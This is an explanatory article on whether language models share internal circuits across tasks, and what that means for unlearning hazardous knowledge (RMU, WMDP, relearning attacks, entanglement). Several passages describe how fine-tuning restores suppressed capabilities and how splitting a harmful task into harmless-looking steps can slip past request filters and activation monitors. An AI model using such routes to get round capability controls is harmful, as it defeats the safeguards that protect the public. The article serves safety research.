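# What reusable internal subroutines in language models would mean for unlearning, capability control and misuse split into harmless steps

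## What are reusable internal subroutines, and why would they matter for controlling a model?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. It uses the same learned numbers, called weights, to translate, do arithmetic, write programs and answer questions about viruses. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside such networks, have found signs that these abilities share some internal parts. Some parts do a small job, such as finding an earlier name in the text and copying it forward, in many different tasks. A reusable subroutine is an internal computation that a model uses for several different tasks. The term comes from programming, where a subroutine is a block of code that many parts of a program can call.

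Reusable subroutines would matter for capability control, which means limiting what a model can do, or for whom, through its training data, its weights or the system around it. Developers would like to remove some abilities from a model, such as help with biological weapons, without affecting the rest. In ordinary software, deleting code that only one feature uses removes only that feature, while deleting a shared sorting routine breaks every feature that sorts. Whether a hazardous ability is more like the single-feature code or the shared routine is an empirical question.

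### Inside a transformer

Most of today's language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of similar layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this design in a way that makes it easy to see how different tasks could share subroutines. The model splits its input into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector passes up through the layers as the "residual stream", which may hold hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

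Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. An attention head moves information between tokens by reading from the stream at one token and writing to it at another. For example, a head can copy a name to the pronoun that stands for it. An MLP block works on one token at a time and consists of many simple units called neurons. Heads and MLP blocks both write by adding their results to the stream. If $x$ is the stream entering a layer, then, leaving out some rescaling, the heads $h$ produce $x' = x + \sum_h h(x)$ and the MLP block $m$ then produces $x'' = x' + m(x')$. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into probabilities for the next token.

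The residual stream is a channel that does no computing of its own. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it, so any later part of the model can read what any earlier part wrote, whatever the text is about. The architecture doesn't separate subjects such as chemistry and poetry. This shared access makes reuse possible, but it doesn't show that reuse happens.

A component is any part of a model that a researcher can switch off or alter separately, such as an attention head, an MLP block or a single neuron. A circuit is a small set of connected components that causes a particular behaviour. To find one, researchers disable components or swap their activity for activity from a different input, and see which changes alter the model's answer. In a well-known early case, researchers found the circuit that lets GPT-2 Small, a model OpenAI released in 2019, correctly complete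 sentences like "When Ana and Tom left the office, Tom handed the keys to" with "Ana". That circuit consists only of attention heads. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) counts this work among the first to reverse-engineer a model's behaviour almost completely.

*Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) notes that different tasks can share attention heads and large parts of a circuit, though *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) cautions against assuming either reuse or its absence in an untested setting. A head shared by two tasks is a subroutine in the programmer's sense only if it performs the same step in both. The tasks may instead share the head because nearly everything the model does needs it.

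### Knowledge and skill

In this field, knowledge means having particular facts, such as the year of a treaty or the host range of a virus. A skill is the ability to perform a type of task, such as debugging a program or planning an experiment. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that knowledge is typically localised in a network, while capabilities arise from many pieces of knowledge interacting and are therefore spread through the model's parameters. They present this as an argument rather than a measured result.

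If they are right, shared subroutines should matter more for skills than for facts. A single fact could plausibly have more or less its own storage, but a skill at finding exploitable flaws in software probably draws on the same parts of the model that are used to read and trace software for ordinary repair work. Skills like this are dual-use, meaning they have both beneficial and harmful uses.

### Unlearning, and two ways to do it

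Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or skills and keeps the rest. Practitioners use two datasets, a forget set that represents what unlearning should remove and a retain set that represents what it should preserve.

Both terms come from an older problem, in which someone asks a company to delete her data after it has trained a model on it. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give the strict definition of unlearning. Let $D$ be the training data and $F \subseteq D$ the forget set, so that the retain set is $R = D \setminus F$. Unlearning succeeds if the resulting model is, at least approximately, indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on $R$. They would like to reserve the word for this case. In safety work, nobody has a list of the training documents that gave a model its grasp of virology. The forget set is instead a sample of hazardous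 text and the retain set a sample of ordinary text. Where the hazard ends is a policy decision, such as whether forgetting how to make bombs includes forgetting the chemistry. The broader use of "unlearning" has stuck anyway, but Yoon and colleagues' distinction matters in practice, because without a retrained model for comparison it is hard to tell whether a model has lost something or merely stopped producing it.

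Gradient ascent is the most direct method. In ordinary training the model assigns a probability to the token that really comes next, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. The training program computes the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the weights raise the loss fastest, and takes a small step the opposite way. Gradient ascent takes the step uphill instead, on text from the forget set:

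$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \, \nabla_\theta \, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim F}\left[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\eta$ for the step size, $x$ for the text so far and $y$ for what follows it. Nothing in this formula refers to anything the model should keep. A passage on pathogens is also a passage of English, and the update pushes on whatever weights helped to predict it. The loss has no ceiling either, since $-\log p$ grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, so the procedure has no natural place to stop. Barez and colleagues note that gradient ascent on all the weights tends to disrupt unrelated knowledge and abilities as well. The usual repair adds a term for the retain set. In the version that Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested, the training program minimises $-L_{\text{forget}}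 + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}$, and the number $\alpha$ sets how strongly to protect the rest.

The other method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), targets the model's internal activity rather than its output. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced RMU and a test to evaluate it, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The test has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, and cost over $200,000 to develop. The questions leave out the most dangerous material and instead cover its precursors, neighbouring topics and ingredients. Each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing would score about 25% by guessing.

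RMU works as follows. The researchers keep a frozen copy of the original model, choose a layer fairly early in the network (layer 7 in Zephyr-7B, a model with seven billion parameters), and draw one random direction $\mathbf{u}$, a vector of length one, which they hold fixed from then on. For hazardous text, the forget loss is the squared distance between the model's activations at that layer and a scaled copy of the random vector:

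$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim F}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x} \lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u} \rVert^2\right]$$

Here $t$ runs over the tokens of the text, $M(t)$ is the activation vector at the chosen layer, and $c$ sets the scale. For harmless text, the retain loss has the same form, except that the target is the frozen copy's activation on the same token. Training minimises $L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}$, with $\alpha = 1200$ for Zephyr-7B, and changes weights only in the MLP blocks of the chosen layer and the two below it. After training, hazardous text produces a large, meaningless vector in the residual stream, and the later layers can make little use of it. Before using a random direction, Li and colleagues steered towards one meant to resemble a novice's understanding. They found that the direction made little difference and that the effect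 came from the size of the activations.

Li and colleagues used biology papers and documents from the code-hosting site GitHub as their forget sets, and text from Wikipedia as their retain set. Zephyr-7B's score fell from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biosecurity questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on cybersecurity, but only from 58.1% to 57.1% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects. The larger Yi-34B had similar results. Within MMLU, however, scores on introductory virology and computer security dropped sharply. This is collateral damage, the loss of knowledge or skill that unlearning was meant to preserve. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the harm to general capabilities.

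The models are now several generations old, but RMU is still in use. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) ranks it among the most widely used unlearning methods, and *DETER* (2026) uses it as the baseline for interventions after training.

### Suppression, removal and the relearning test

After unlearning, a model may score low on hazardous questions because the capability was removed, or because it was suppressed and can still be restored with little effort. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, places a middle level between the two, at which the internal traces of the forget set are weakened but still present, and treats removal in large models as an open problem. Suppression can even involve learning something new. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes neurons that come to suppress the target knowledge during unlearning, while the knowledge stays in the model.

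Li and colleagues checked RMU for this and got mixed results. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the right answer from a model's internal activations, and the probes did only slightly better than chance. An automated search for prompts that break safeguards failed after 2,500 steps on the unlearned Yi-34B but succeeded in fewer than 50 on the original. They tried this on only two prompts. When they fine-tuned (further trained) an unlearned model on the cybersecurity forget set, its performance on the questions came back. They had excluded this attack from their threat model because a company that keeps its weights private can always unlearn as the last step before release. They also conceded that a method that changes three layers may obscure knowledge more than it deletes it.

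In the relearning test, researchers deliberately do this kind of fine-tuning with a little relevant data. If the capability returns quickly, it was probably still in the model. The test isn't conclusive, because fine-tuning also teaches, and a fast recovery might just mean that the material is easy to learn.

Deeb and Roger found a way round this for facts. They collected facts that don't help in guessing one another, such as the years of twentieth-century events, and unlearned all of them. Then they split the facts into a training part $T$ and a held-out part $V$, fine-tuned the model on $T$, and tested it on $V$. Nothing in $T$ teaches the answers in $V$, so any knowledge of $V$ that reappears must still have been in the weights. With 628 facts in $T$ and 157 in $V$, mostly on Meta's Llama 3 8B, they recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy for every method they tried, including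 RMU and the balanced form of gradient ascent. This result applies to knowledge from the model's original training, and to unlearning that lowered accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5%.

The trick is harder to apply to skills. Deeb and Roger had to filter the WMDP questions before using them, partly because some tested skills and several drew on the same information. A skill is not made up of independent pieces, and practice on some examples is supposed to help with others. A relearning test for a skill therefore needs a different baseline. Ideally, it would compare how fast the unlearned model and a model that never had the skill learn it.

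Shared subroutines may explain why unlearning so often suppresses a skill instead of removing it. Suppose a hazardous skill consists mostly of parts that harmless skills also use, plus a few connections between them. Unlearning that spares the harmless skills must then leave those parts working, so fine-tuning only has to restore the connections. This is a conjecture, and a competing explanation is that current methods are too shallow. The two explanations lead to different predictions, because a better method would solve the problem only if shallowness were the cause.

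### Reuse inside a model and tasks split by a user

Task decomposition means splitting one task into smaller requests or steps, each of which can look harmless. A person or program does this from outside the model, perhaps using several models, and then combines the answers. It is easy to confuse with internal reuse, which is a property of the network and is present even when a user makes a single request in plain words. Decomposition does not require reuse, since a model with fully separate machinery for every skill could still answer ten innocent questions whose answers are dangerous when combined. Both involve composition, which means combining separate facts, skills or steps to do something that none of them does alone.

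The immediate worry for people who build safeguards is whether removing a hazardous skill must damage harmless ones because they share parts, or whether the damage comes from blunt methods. They also need to know whether harmless parts can be combined into something hazardous. The model might do this internally by rebuilding a skill it has lost (Barez and colleagues give the example of security exploits reassembled from basic programming concepts), or a user could combine the parts outside the model. If so, request filters and monitors on internal activations may have nothing to detect, because each component, request or step may look harmless when examined alone.

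## How far do language models use the same internal parts for different tasks?

Researchers usually look for shared parts by finding the circuits for two tasks and counting the components that appear in both. Early comparisons found a lot of overlap between tasks that need similar steps. Later work also found heavy overlap between tasks that seem to have little in common, which makes it harder to say what the overlap means.

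### Circuits shared by related tasks

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares the circuits a model uses for two tasks. The first task is indirect object identification (IOI), which includes completing the sentence about Ana and Tom. The second is called Colored Objects. A typical prompt describes a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter on a table, then asks for the colour of the pencil. GPT-2 Small did badly at Colored Objects, so the researchers used the larger GPT-2 Medium, after checking that it also had the IOI circuit.

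They found both circuits by path patching. They ran the model on two prompts that differed in one detail and so had different answers, and stored the activity of every component. Then they reran one prompt, replacing a single head's output with its output on the other prompt. They held later heads at their stored values, except for those whose response they wanted to measure. If the swap shifted the model's preference between the two answers, the head mattered along that path. They worked backwards from the output in this way until they had a chain of heads for each task.

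In the IOI task, some early heads respond to the repeated name, Tom. Their output drives "inhibition heads", which lower the weight that later "mover heads" give to Tom. The mover heads copy the name with the most weight, so the model answers "Ana". In Colored Objects, many of the same early heads respond to the repeated word "pencil", and "content gatherer heads" use that signal to direct the mover heads towards the right colour. Among the 2% of heads that mattered most, 25 of 32 (78%) belonged to both circuits. The IOI circuit had three inhibition heads and a "negative mover head", which makes whatever it focuses on less likely, while the Colored Objects circuit had three content gatherer heads instead.

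A second experiment gives better evidence of reuse than the overlap does. GPT-2 Medium always named one of the three colours on the table, but it was right only 49.6% of the time. Its inhibition heads were active on these prompts but didn't single out the wrong colours. When Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and the negative mover head to focus on the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%. They needed the right answer to know which colours were wrong, so the accuracy isn't very impressive. It is more informative that the mover heads, which the researchers left alone, gave less weight to the wrong colours, as expected from the IOI circuit. The inhibition heads therefore affect the mover heads in the same way in both tasks, as a subroutine should.

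Merullo and colleagues had picked Colored Objects because it seemed to need a similar strategy to IOI. Two less similar tasks overlapped with IOI much less: choosing a plausible end year for an event shared 3 of its 18 components, and naming capital cities shared 4 of 16. The overlap between IOI and Colored Objects also shrank in larger models. Of the ten most important heads for each task, five were the same in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But several of the XL model's heads still did the same job in both tasks. A larger model may have several heads that can perform a step, so two tasks could use the same method without using the same parts.

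*Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (Lan, Torr and Barez, 2023) studied three tasks that are even more similar: continuing a series of numerals, number words or months. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits for these tasks shared a group of attention heads. One head picks out items that are in order, another passes the recent items on to the end of the text, and a third focuses on the last item and promotes its successor. Most of the computation that finds the successor seems to happen in an MLP block. Removing any one of these heads cut performance on each task by 28% to 73%.

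The researchers found similar heads in Llama-2-7B and tested what else depended on the circuits. When they disabled the heads from any one of the three circuits, the model failed on 98–100% of two-digit additions and 92–96% of subtractions, compared with about 33% and 20% when they disabled randomly chosen heads. Deleting the ability to list months in this way would therefore also delete arithmetic. But the random heads are a limited control because they don't show whether the circuits contain heads that nearly every task needs.

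Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, trained a small model of 58 million parameters on ten operations on strings of symbols, such as copying a string or reversing it. For each operation, they searched for the smallest set of individual activations that could reproduce the model's output while fixing the others at their average values. The circuits for repeating a string, doubling its last symbol and swapping its two ends were also good at plain copying, which is much of what these operations do. Mondorf and colleagues could also merge circuits to account for more complex operations. This is close to how a programmer combines subroutines, but the conditions were unusually favourable because the model learned only these operations and their combinations, from a dataset designed around composition.

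### Consistency and specificity

Two related tasks may share a head because both use the same step or because the model needs that head for nearly everything, and comparing only related tasks can't show which. Michael Li and Nishant Subramani tried to distinguish these explanations in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* by comparing tasks with little in common. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and hard halves of ARC, a set of school science questions. They used five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters each.

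They first found a circuit for each prompt. Testing every component separately would have taken too many runs, so they estimated each component's effect. They paired each prompt with an altered version that has a different answer, and measured how much each component's activity changed between the two. A component's score is this change multiplied by the gradient of the right answer's log-probability with respect to that activity, which estimates how much the change affects the log-probability. They used two methods to calculate the gradient. EAP-IG averages it over several points between the two prompts, and RelP uses modified gradient rules. The 10% of components with the highest scores form the prompt's circuit, $C_i$.

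The circuit for the whole task contains the components that recur in at least a fraction $P$ of the $n = 1000$ prompt circuits:

$$S_P = \left\{ c : \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\{c \in C_i\} \ge P \right\}$$

In the main results, $P$ is 50%. A circuit is consistent if these recurring components make up most of each prompt's own circuit. The researchers measure this with the average of $|S_P \cap C_i| / |C_i|$, which they call reuse, meaning reuse across prompts of the same task.

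To measure whether a circuit is specific to its task, they set the activity of its components to zero and checked the model's accuracy on all six tasks. Let $d(A, B)$ be the accuracy that task $A$ loses when they disable task $B$'s circuit. With five other tasks to compare, the specificity gap for task $A$ is

$$\text{gap}(A) = d(A, A) - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} d(A, B)$$

The gap is the damage to a task from disabling its own circuit, minus the average damage from disabling each of the other tasks' circuits. A gap of zero means that disabling another task's circuit does just as much damage on average.

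Li and Subramani ran this analysis twice, once with whole attention heads and MLP blocks as the units and once with individual MLP neurons. The table gives the median reuse and the average gap.

| Unit | Reuse across prompts (EAP-IG / RelP) | Specificity gap in percentage points (EAP-IG / RelP) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% / 78.4% | 0.7 / 5.4 |
| MLP neurons | 3.9% / 4.5% | 29.4 / 26.8 |

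Whole components recur from prompt to prompt but are hardly specific to a task. Neurons are much more task-specific, but few of them recur. The researchers found the same pattern when they replaced activity with its average value instead of zero.

The smallest gap, 0.7 points, is probably partly due to how many MLP blocks the circuits contain. EAP-IG favours these blocks so strongly that the average prompt circuit in Gemma 2 2B contains 20 to 24 of the model's 26, depending on the task. A model without most of its MLP blocks probably can't do much of anything, so specific damage would be surprising. But this doesn't fully explain the result, because the gap stayed small in most cases when the researchers halved the size of the circuits. In circuits a tenth of the original size, the one for addition was specific in most models.

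The two scoring methods also produce different circuits for the same task. Their whole-component circuits had an average overlap of 0.23, where 0 means no shared components and 1 means identical circuits. Circuits for two different tasks, both scored with EAP-IG, had an average overlap of 0.56. The choice of method can therefore change a circuit more than the choice of task can, which is a reason for caution about any single overlap figure, including the 78% from GPT-2 Medium.

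### The shared components, and the exception of addition

In Llama-3.2-3B, all six EAP-IG circuits shared 17 components: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One head gives most of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, 7.9 times as much as to the body of the prompt. Researchers call such a head an attention sink, and it doesn't seem to perform a step of any particular task. Another head focuses on the tokens that matter to the task, such as the digits in addition or the names in IOI, which makes it more like a general-purpose subroutine for finding relevant material. The third divides its attention between the start marker and the prompt, where it attends more to the answer labels of multiple-choice questions. Li and Subramani didn't analyse the 14 MLP blocks, so most of the shared set remains unexplained.

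They also compared pairs of tasks, separating the components that both tasks' circuits used from those that only one used. Disabling the components exclusive to one task usually hurt the other tasks about as much as that task, or more. The exception was addition, where disabling the exclusive components removed 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

This seems to conflict with Lan and colleagues' finding that addition fails when the heads for continuing a sequence are missing, but the two studies used different comparison tasks. Li and Subramani compared addition with Boolean logic, name completion and multiple-choice questions, and tested neither subtraction nor counting. A component can be specific to addition when compared with science questions and still be needed for subtraction. Specificity depends on which other tasks are tested, and a developer trying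 to remove a hazardous skill cares most about the harmless skills closest to it.

### Sparse features and attribution graphs

Neurons may be the wrong unit for measuring how much two tasks share, because two tasks can use the same neuron without sharing any computation. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, probably because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, an arrangement called superposition. Researchers try to separate these concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to express the model's activity as a combination of many "features", only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept.

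Li and Subramani repeated their experiments on Gemma 2 2B with such features and found nearly the same trade-off as with neurons. Average reuse was higher for features than for neurons (17.3% against 9.4%), mostly because of addition, where it rose from 4% to 41%. Reuse of whole components was at least 91% on every task. The average specificity gap was 28.3% of a task's original accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons. Features gave a more compact description, with about 226 in the average task circuit compared with 2,242 neurons.

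A circuit built from features that recur across prompts can miss the features that determine the answer. When the researchers disabled the 256 features that recurred across IOI prompts, accuracy stayed at 100%, but disabling the highest-scoring features for each prompt made the right name far less likely. They concluded that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from prompt to prompt.

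Attribution graphs trace a model's computation for one prompt at a time. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in 2024. They built a more readable replacement for the model's MLP layers from 30 million features, then graphed how the active features influence one another and the output. Because the graph describes the replacement, they checked it by changing the corresponding activity in the original model.

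One of their prompts asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". It also shows a more direct route to the answer. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The step that turns a state into its capital thus accepts different inputs, much like a subroutine called with a new argument. Swaps to places that aren't US states sometimes required a stronger intervention, so this step may not be fully general.

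Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, points to another result in the same work, where the model uses similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages. If language and content are partly separate, a model might not need separate circuits for a hazardous topic in every language. That would help a developer remove the topic from all languages at once, but more languages would also depend on whatever the developer changes.

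These examples show that reuse occurs, but not how common it is. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried and chose their published cases from those successes. Even in those cases, they think they captured only a small fraction of the mechanism. Their method also takes the original model's attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain how attention heads produce those patterns, which is the main subject of the IOI work.

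Research on arithmetic suggests that tasks can share a way of representing information as well as components. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix. Their interventions indicated that the models rely strongly on the helix for addition and subtraction, and that it also plays a part in multiplication, integer division and modular arithmetic. They propose that the models add two numbers by combining their helices into the helix of the sum. The helix is more like a file format that several programs can read than a subroutine. Damaging it would still hurt every task that uses it, even if each task had its own heads and neurons for the rest of the work.

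### Does a shared part mean a shared algorithm?

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* criticises the earlier overlap studies for treating shared components as evidence of a shared algorithm. The 14 shared MLP blocks in Llama-3.2-3B might store facts or put tokens into a form that later layers can use, which any task would need. They might also contain separate computations for separate tasks, packed into the same block by superposition. Either way, the overlap would not show that the model uses the same method for addition and science questions.

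This criticism is strongest against a bare count of shared components and weaker against the repair experiment of Merullo and colleagues, who changed one group of heads and observed the predicted response in another. If a head were merely necessary for everything, there would be no reason to expect that response. The low overlap they found with unrelated tasks also counts against the idea that the shared heads were only general-purpose components. Their path patching traced effects between attention heads and let the MLP blocks recompute freely, so the comparison of IOI with Colored Objects mostly left out the MLP blocks, which dominate the shared set in the later work. The two sets of results are therefore easier to reconcile than they first seem, because attention heads can perform recognisable steps for a family of similar tasks while MLP blocks do work that nearly every task depends on.

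The mover heads of GPT-2 XL suggest that two tasks can use the same method without sharing parts. How either pattern extends to the largest current models is unclear. Li and Subramani tested only models with up to 4 billion parameters, and no tasks with several steps or long answers. They suggest that a larger model might have room for circuits that are both consistent and specific. They also followed one model, OLMo-2-1B, through its training on about 4 trillion tokens. Whole components recurred most across prompts within the first 32 billion tokens and less later, so circuits may also become less stable with more training.

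### What this means for switching off one task

A developer who works with whole attention heads and MLP blocks can use a sample of prompts to find most of the components that matter for other prompts of the same kind. Different tasks share these components heavily, so disabling them would do broad damage, which rules out deletion as an unlearning method. Sharing doesn't rule out unlearning altogether, because a developer can change what a shared block does without disabling it. RMU, for example, changes how a few MLP blocks respond to hazardous text. How much collateral damage such methods cause has to be measured separately.

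Neurons offer a narrower target, but disabling them still affects other tasks. In Gemma 2 2B, disabling a task's own neuron circuit removed all of the model's accuracy on addition and 55–72% on the three sets of multiple-choice questions. Disabling another task's circuit reduced accuracy on these four tasks by 26–31%. The low reuse is a further problem, because the recurring neurons make up only about 4% of a typical prompt's circuit. They matter a great deal in most tasks, but on IOI the model did just as well without them. A developer could disable more neurons to cover more prompts, but the intervention would be less precise. When Li and Subramani enlarged the prompt circuits from 10% to 30% of all neurons, the specificity gap fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points under EAP-IG and from 26.8 to 14.8 under RelP. Using sparse features instead of neurons leaves fewer units to inspect but doesn't avoid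 this trade-off.

The neuron results may also overstate how separable hazardous skills are from harmless ones, because most of the six tasks are very different from one another. Only the two halves of ARC are closely related. Their neuron circuits overlapped by 0.35 to 0.56, while no other pair exceeded 0.19. Work on a dangerous pathogen and work on a vaccine against it are probably more like the two halves of ARC than like addition and Boolean logic. If so, they would share many neurons as well as whole components.

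## Does shared structure cause collateral damage when a model unlearns?

Entanglement is the degree to which two domains of knowledge or skill share structure inside a model. More entanglement should cause more collateral damage, since an edit to shared structure affects everything that uses it. Whether it does depends on exactly what the two domains share, and experiments have to measure the size of the effect.

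### A worked example

Suppose a hypothetical model has a hazardous skill that needs four parts, a, b, c and d. It also has three harmless skills, which need a and b, b and c, and a and c respectively. Only the hazardous skill needs d, so a developer can delete d without breaking the harmless skills. Deleting a, b or c would also stop the hazardous skill, but would break two harmless ones.

Now add a fourth harmless skill, which uses c and d. Every deletion now costs something: one harmless skill for d, two for a or b, and three for c. More generally, let $H$ be the set of parts that the hazardous skill needs, and let $S_1, \dots, S_n$ be the sets that the harmless skills need. A free deletion exists only if

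$$H \not\subseteq S_1 \cup S_2 \cup \dots \cup S_n$$

A developer can delete part of the hazardous skill without damaging a harmless one only if the hazardous skill has at least one part that no harmless skill uses. None of the four harmless skills looks much like the hazardous one, and none uses more than half of its parts, but together they use all of them. A developer who compared the hazardous skill with one harmless skill at a time would always find parts that the harmless skill didn't use, and could wrongly conclude that some part was safe to delete. Large models have many harmless skills, so together these plausibly use every part of most hazardous skills built from general-purpose steps.

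Even then, a developer may have two ways to avoid the damage. The first may work if the part does different jobs along different directions. Suppose the part multiplies its input vector $x$ by a matrix $W$, and hazardous text produces inputs with a component along some direction $v$ that is at right angles to every input from harmless text. The developer can replace $W$ with $W + uv^\top$, where $u$ is any nonzero vector. This adds $u(v \cdot x)$ to the output, which is zero for harmless text but not for hazardous text. Real directions are unlikely to be exactly at right angles, so the edit would avoid only some of the damage. Some unlearning methods that try to spare shared representations rely on this idea.

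A developer may also be able to avoid collateral damage by breaking a connection that only the hazardous skill uses, even if harmless skills use the parts it connects. In the example, no harmless skill uses b and d together. If the hazardous skill needs d to read what b writes, the developer could break that link and keep all four harmless skills. Because b and d are connected through the transformer's shared residual stream, the developer would have to change how d reads the stream so that it no longer picks up b's contribution. This again means finding a direction that the harmless skills don't need.

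Sharing parts therefore makes damage unavoidable only if the skills also share the relevant directions and connections.

### Overlap and damage in image models

Researchers first measured the effect of entanglement in image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into categories. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, represented each training image by its embedding, the vector that the network computes just before it chooses a category. Let $\phi_i$ be the embedding of image $i$, $\mu_F$ and $\mu_R$ the average embeddings of the forget set $F$ and the retain set $R$, and $\mu$ the average over all training images. Their entanglement score is

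$$\text{ES} = \frac{\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R} \lVert\phi_i - \mu_R\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{j \in F} \lVert\phi_j - \mu_F\rVert^2}{\frac{1}{2}\left(\lVert\mu_R - \mu\rVert^2 + \lVert\mu_F - \mu\rVert^2\right)}$$

The numerator measures how spread out each set is, and the denominator measures how far apart their centres are. A high score means the two sets overlap heavily.

Zhao and colleagues built forget sets of 3,000 images with low, medium and high entanglement (scores of about 310, 1,077 and 1,612 on the CIFAR-10 dataset). They unlearned each set with several methods and compared each resulting model's accuracy with that of a model retrained without those images. All the methods did worse at high entanglement, and the worst were those that teach the model wrong labels for the images it should forget. They suggest that when an image to keep lies very close to an image to forget,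 the model applies the wrong label to both.

Image generators provide a formal version of the argument. In Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, the task is to make a model unable to draw one kind of object, such as a horse, while it can still draw similar ones, such as a donkey. The researchers recorded the activity at one layer for many prompts. The region of a concept $c$, written $\mathcal{R}_c$, contains the activity vectors of all prompts that lead to a picture of it, plus a small margin around them. The entanglement coefficient is the share of the target's region that other concepts also occupy:

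$$\kappa = \frac{\text{vol}\left(\mathcal{R}_{c} \cap \bigcup_{c' \neq c} \mathcal{R}_{c'}\right)}{\text{vol}\left(\mathcal{R}_{c}\right)}$$

Suppose that after unlearning, no prompt produces a horse with probability above $\varepsilon$. Let $\gamma$ be the average distance that unlearning moves the activity for prompts about other concepts. Wang and colleagues prove that

$$\gamma \geq \kappa \, \frac{1 - \varepsilon}{L}$$

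The constant $L$ limits how much the probability of drawing a concept can change when the model's activity moves by a given distance. If a model that reliably draws horses is changed to draw them with probability $\varepsilon$, its activity on horse prompts must therefore move by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$. Some donkey prompts produce activity in the same region, so their activity has to move too. The proof requires a further assumption to derive the share of other prompts affected from the overlap of the regions.

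When $\kappa$ is zero, as when only the hazardous skill uses d, the bound allows erasure without shifting activity that belongs to other concepts. When $\kappa$ is above zero, perfect erasure must shift some of that activity. But $\gamma$ counts every shift, even one that leaves the picture of the donkey just as good, so the theorem doesn't rule out an edit along a direction that matters only for horses.

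In practice, pictures of related concepts did get worse. Thirteen methods were tested on the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.4, with dog, bear, horse, cat and castle as the concepts to erase. No method averaged both above 90% on erasure and above 80% on preserving related concepts. TRUST, which is designed to limit side effects, scored 94.2% on erasure and 76.4% on preservation. The more aggressive STEREO scored 99.8% and 18.0%. STEREO also did more damage where the estimated overlap, $\kappa$, was higher. It preserved 32% of performance on related concepts for castle ($\kappa$ = 0.27) and under 2% for dog ($\kappa$ = 0.89).

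Overlap probably explains only part of the damage, because STEREO cut performance on castle's neighbours by two-thirds even though only about a quarter of castle's region overlapped with theirs. When Wang and colleagues tested five more objects with four of the methods, average preservation was only slightly lower for the most entangled object (58.8%) than for the least entangled (65.0%).

In both studies, the things being forgotten also differ in other ways that could affect the damage. Dogs differ from castles in more than their overlap with other concepts, and Zhao's forget sets differed in how far their images lay from the average image.

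### A controlled test in language models

In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) kept the data and the unlearning methods the same and varied the model. They trained six 254-million-parameter language models on English Wikipedia. The forget set was all biology articles, about 3.7% of the text. Articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment formed an "adjacent" set, and all other articles formed the retain set.

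One model was trained normally. The others used a form of gradient routing, in which the type of data determines which parameters can learn from it, for the last 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of training, or for all of it. Developers can also use gradient routing to remove a topic by deleting the parameters reserved for it. The researchers kept those parameters and used the technique only to produce models with different degrees of entanglement.

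They then checked whether gradient routing had separated biology from the other topics. They averaged each model's final-layer activity over a passage to get one vector, and compared the vectors of biology passages with those of other passages. They measured the separation with a score like the one Zhao and colleagues introduced and with two standard statistical distances between sets of vectors. By all three measures, biology moved away from the other topics as the share of gradient routing rose. Most of the change came between the 40% and 60% models, so the six models fall into an entangled group of three and a separated group of three. The adjacent and retain sets, which the training had treated alike, also moved apart, but by a quarter to a third as much.

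The researchers applied three unlearning methods to every model. RMU scrambles the model's internal activity on hazardous text. Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) is a balanced form of gradient ascent that concentrates on tokens the model predicts confidently. Weight divergence regularisation (WDR) trains the model only on the retain set while pushing its weights away from their original values, so that knowledge outside the retain set decays.

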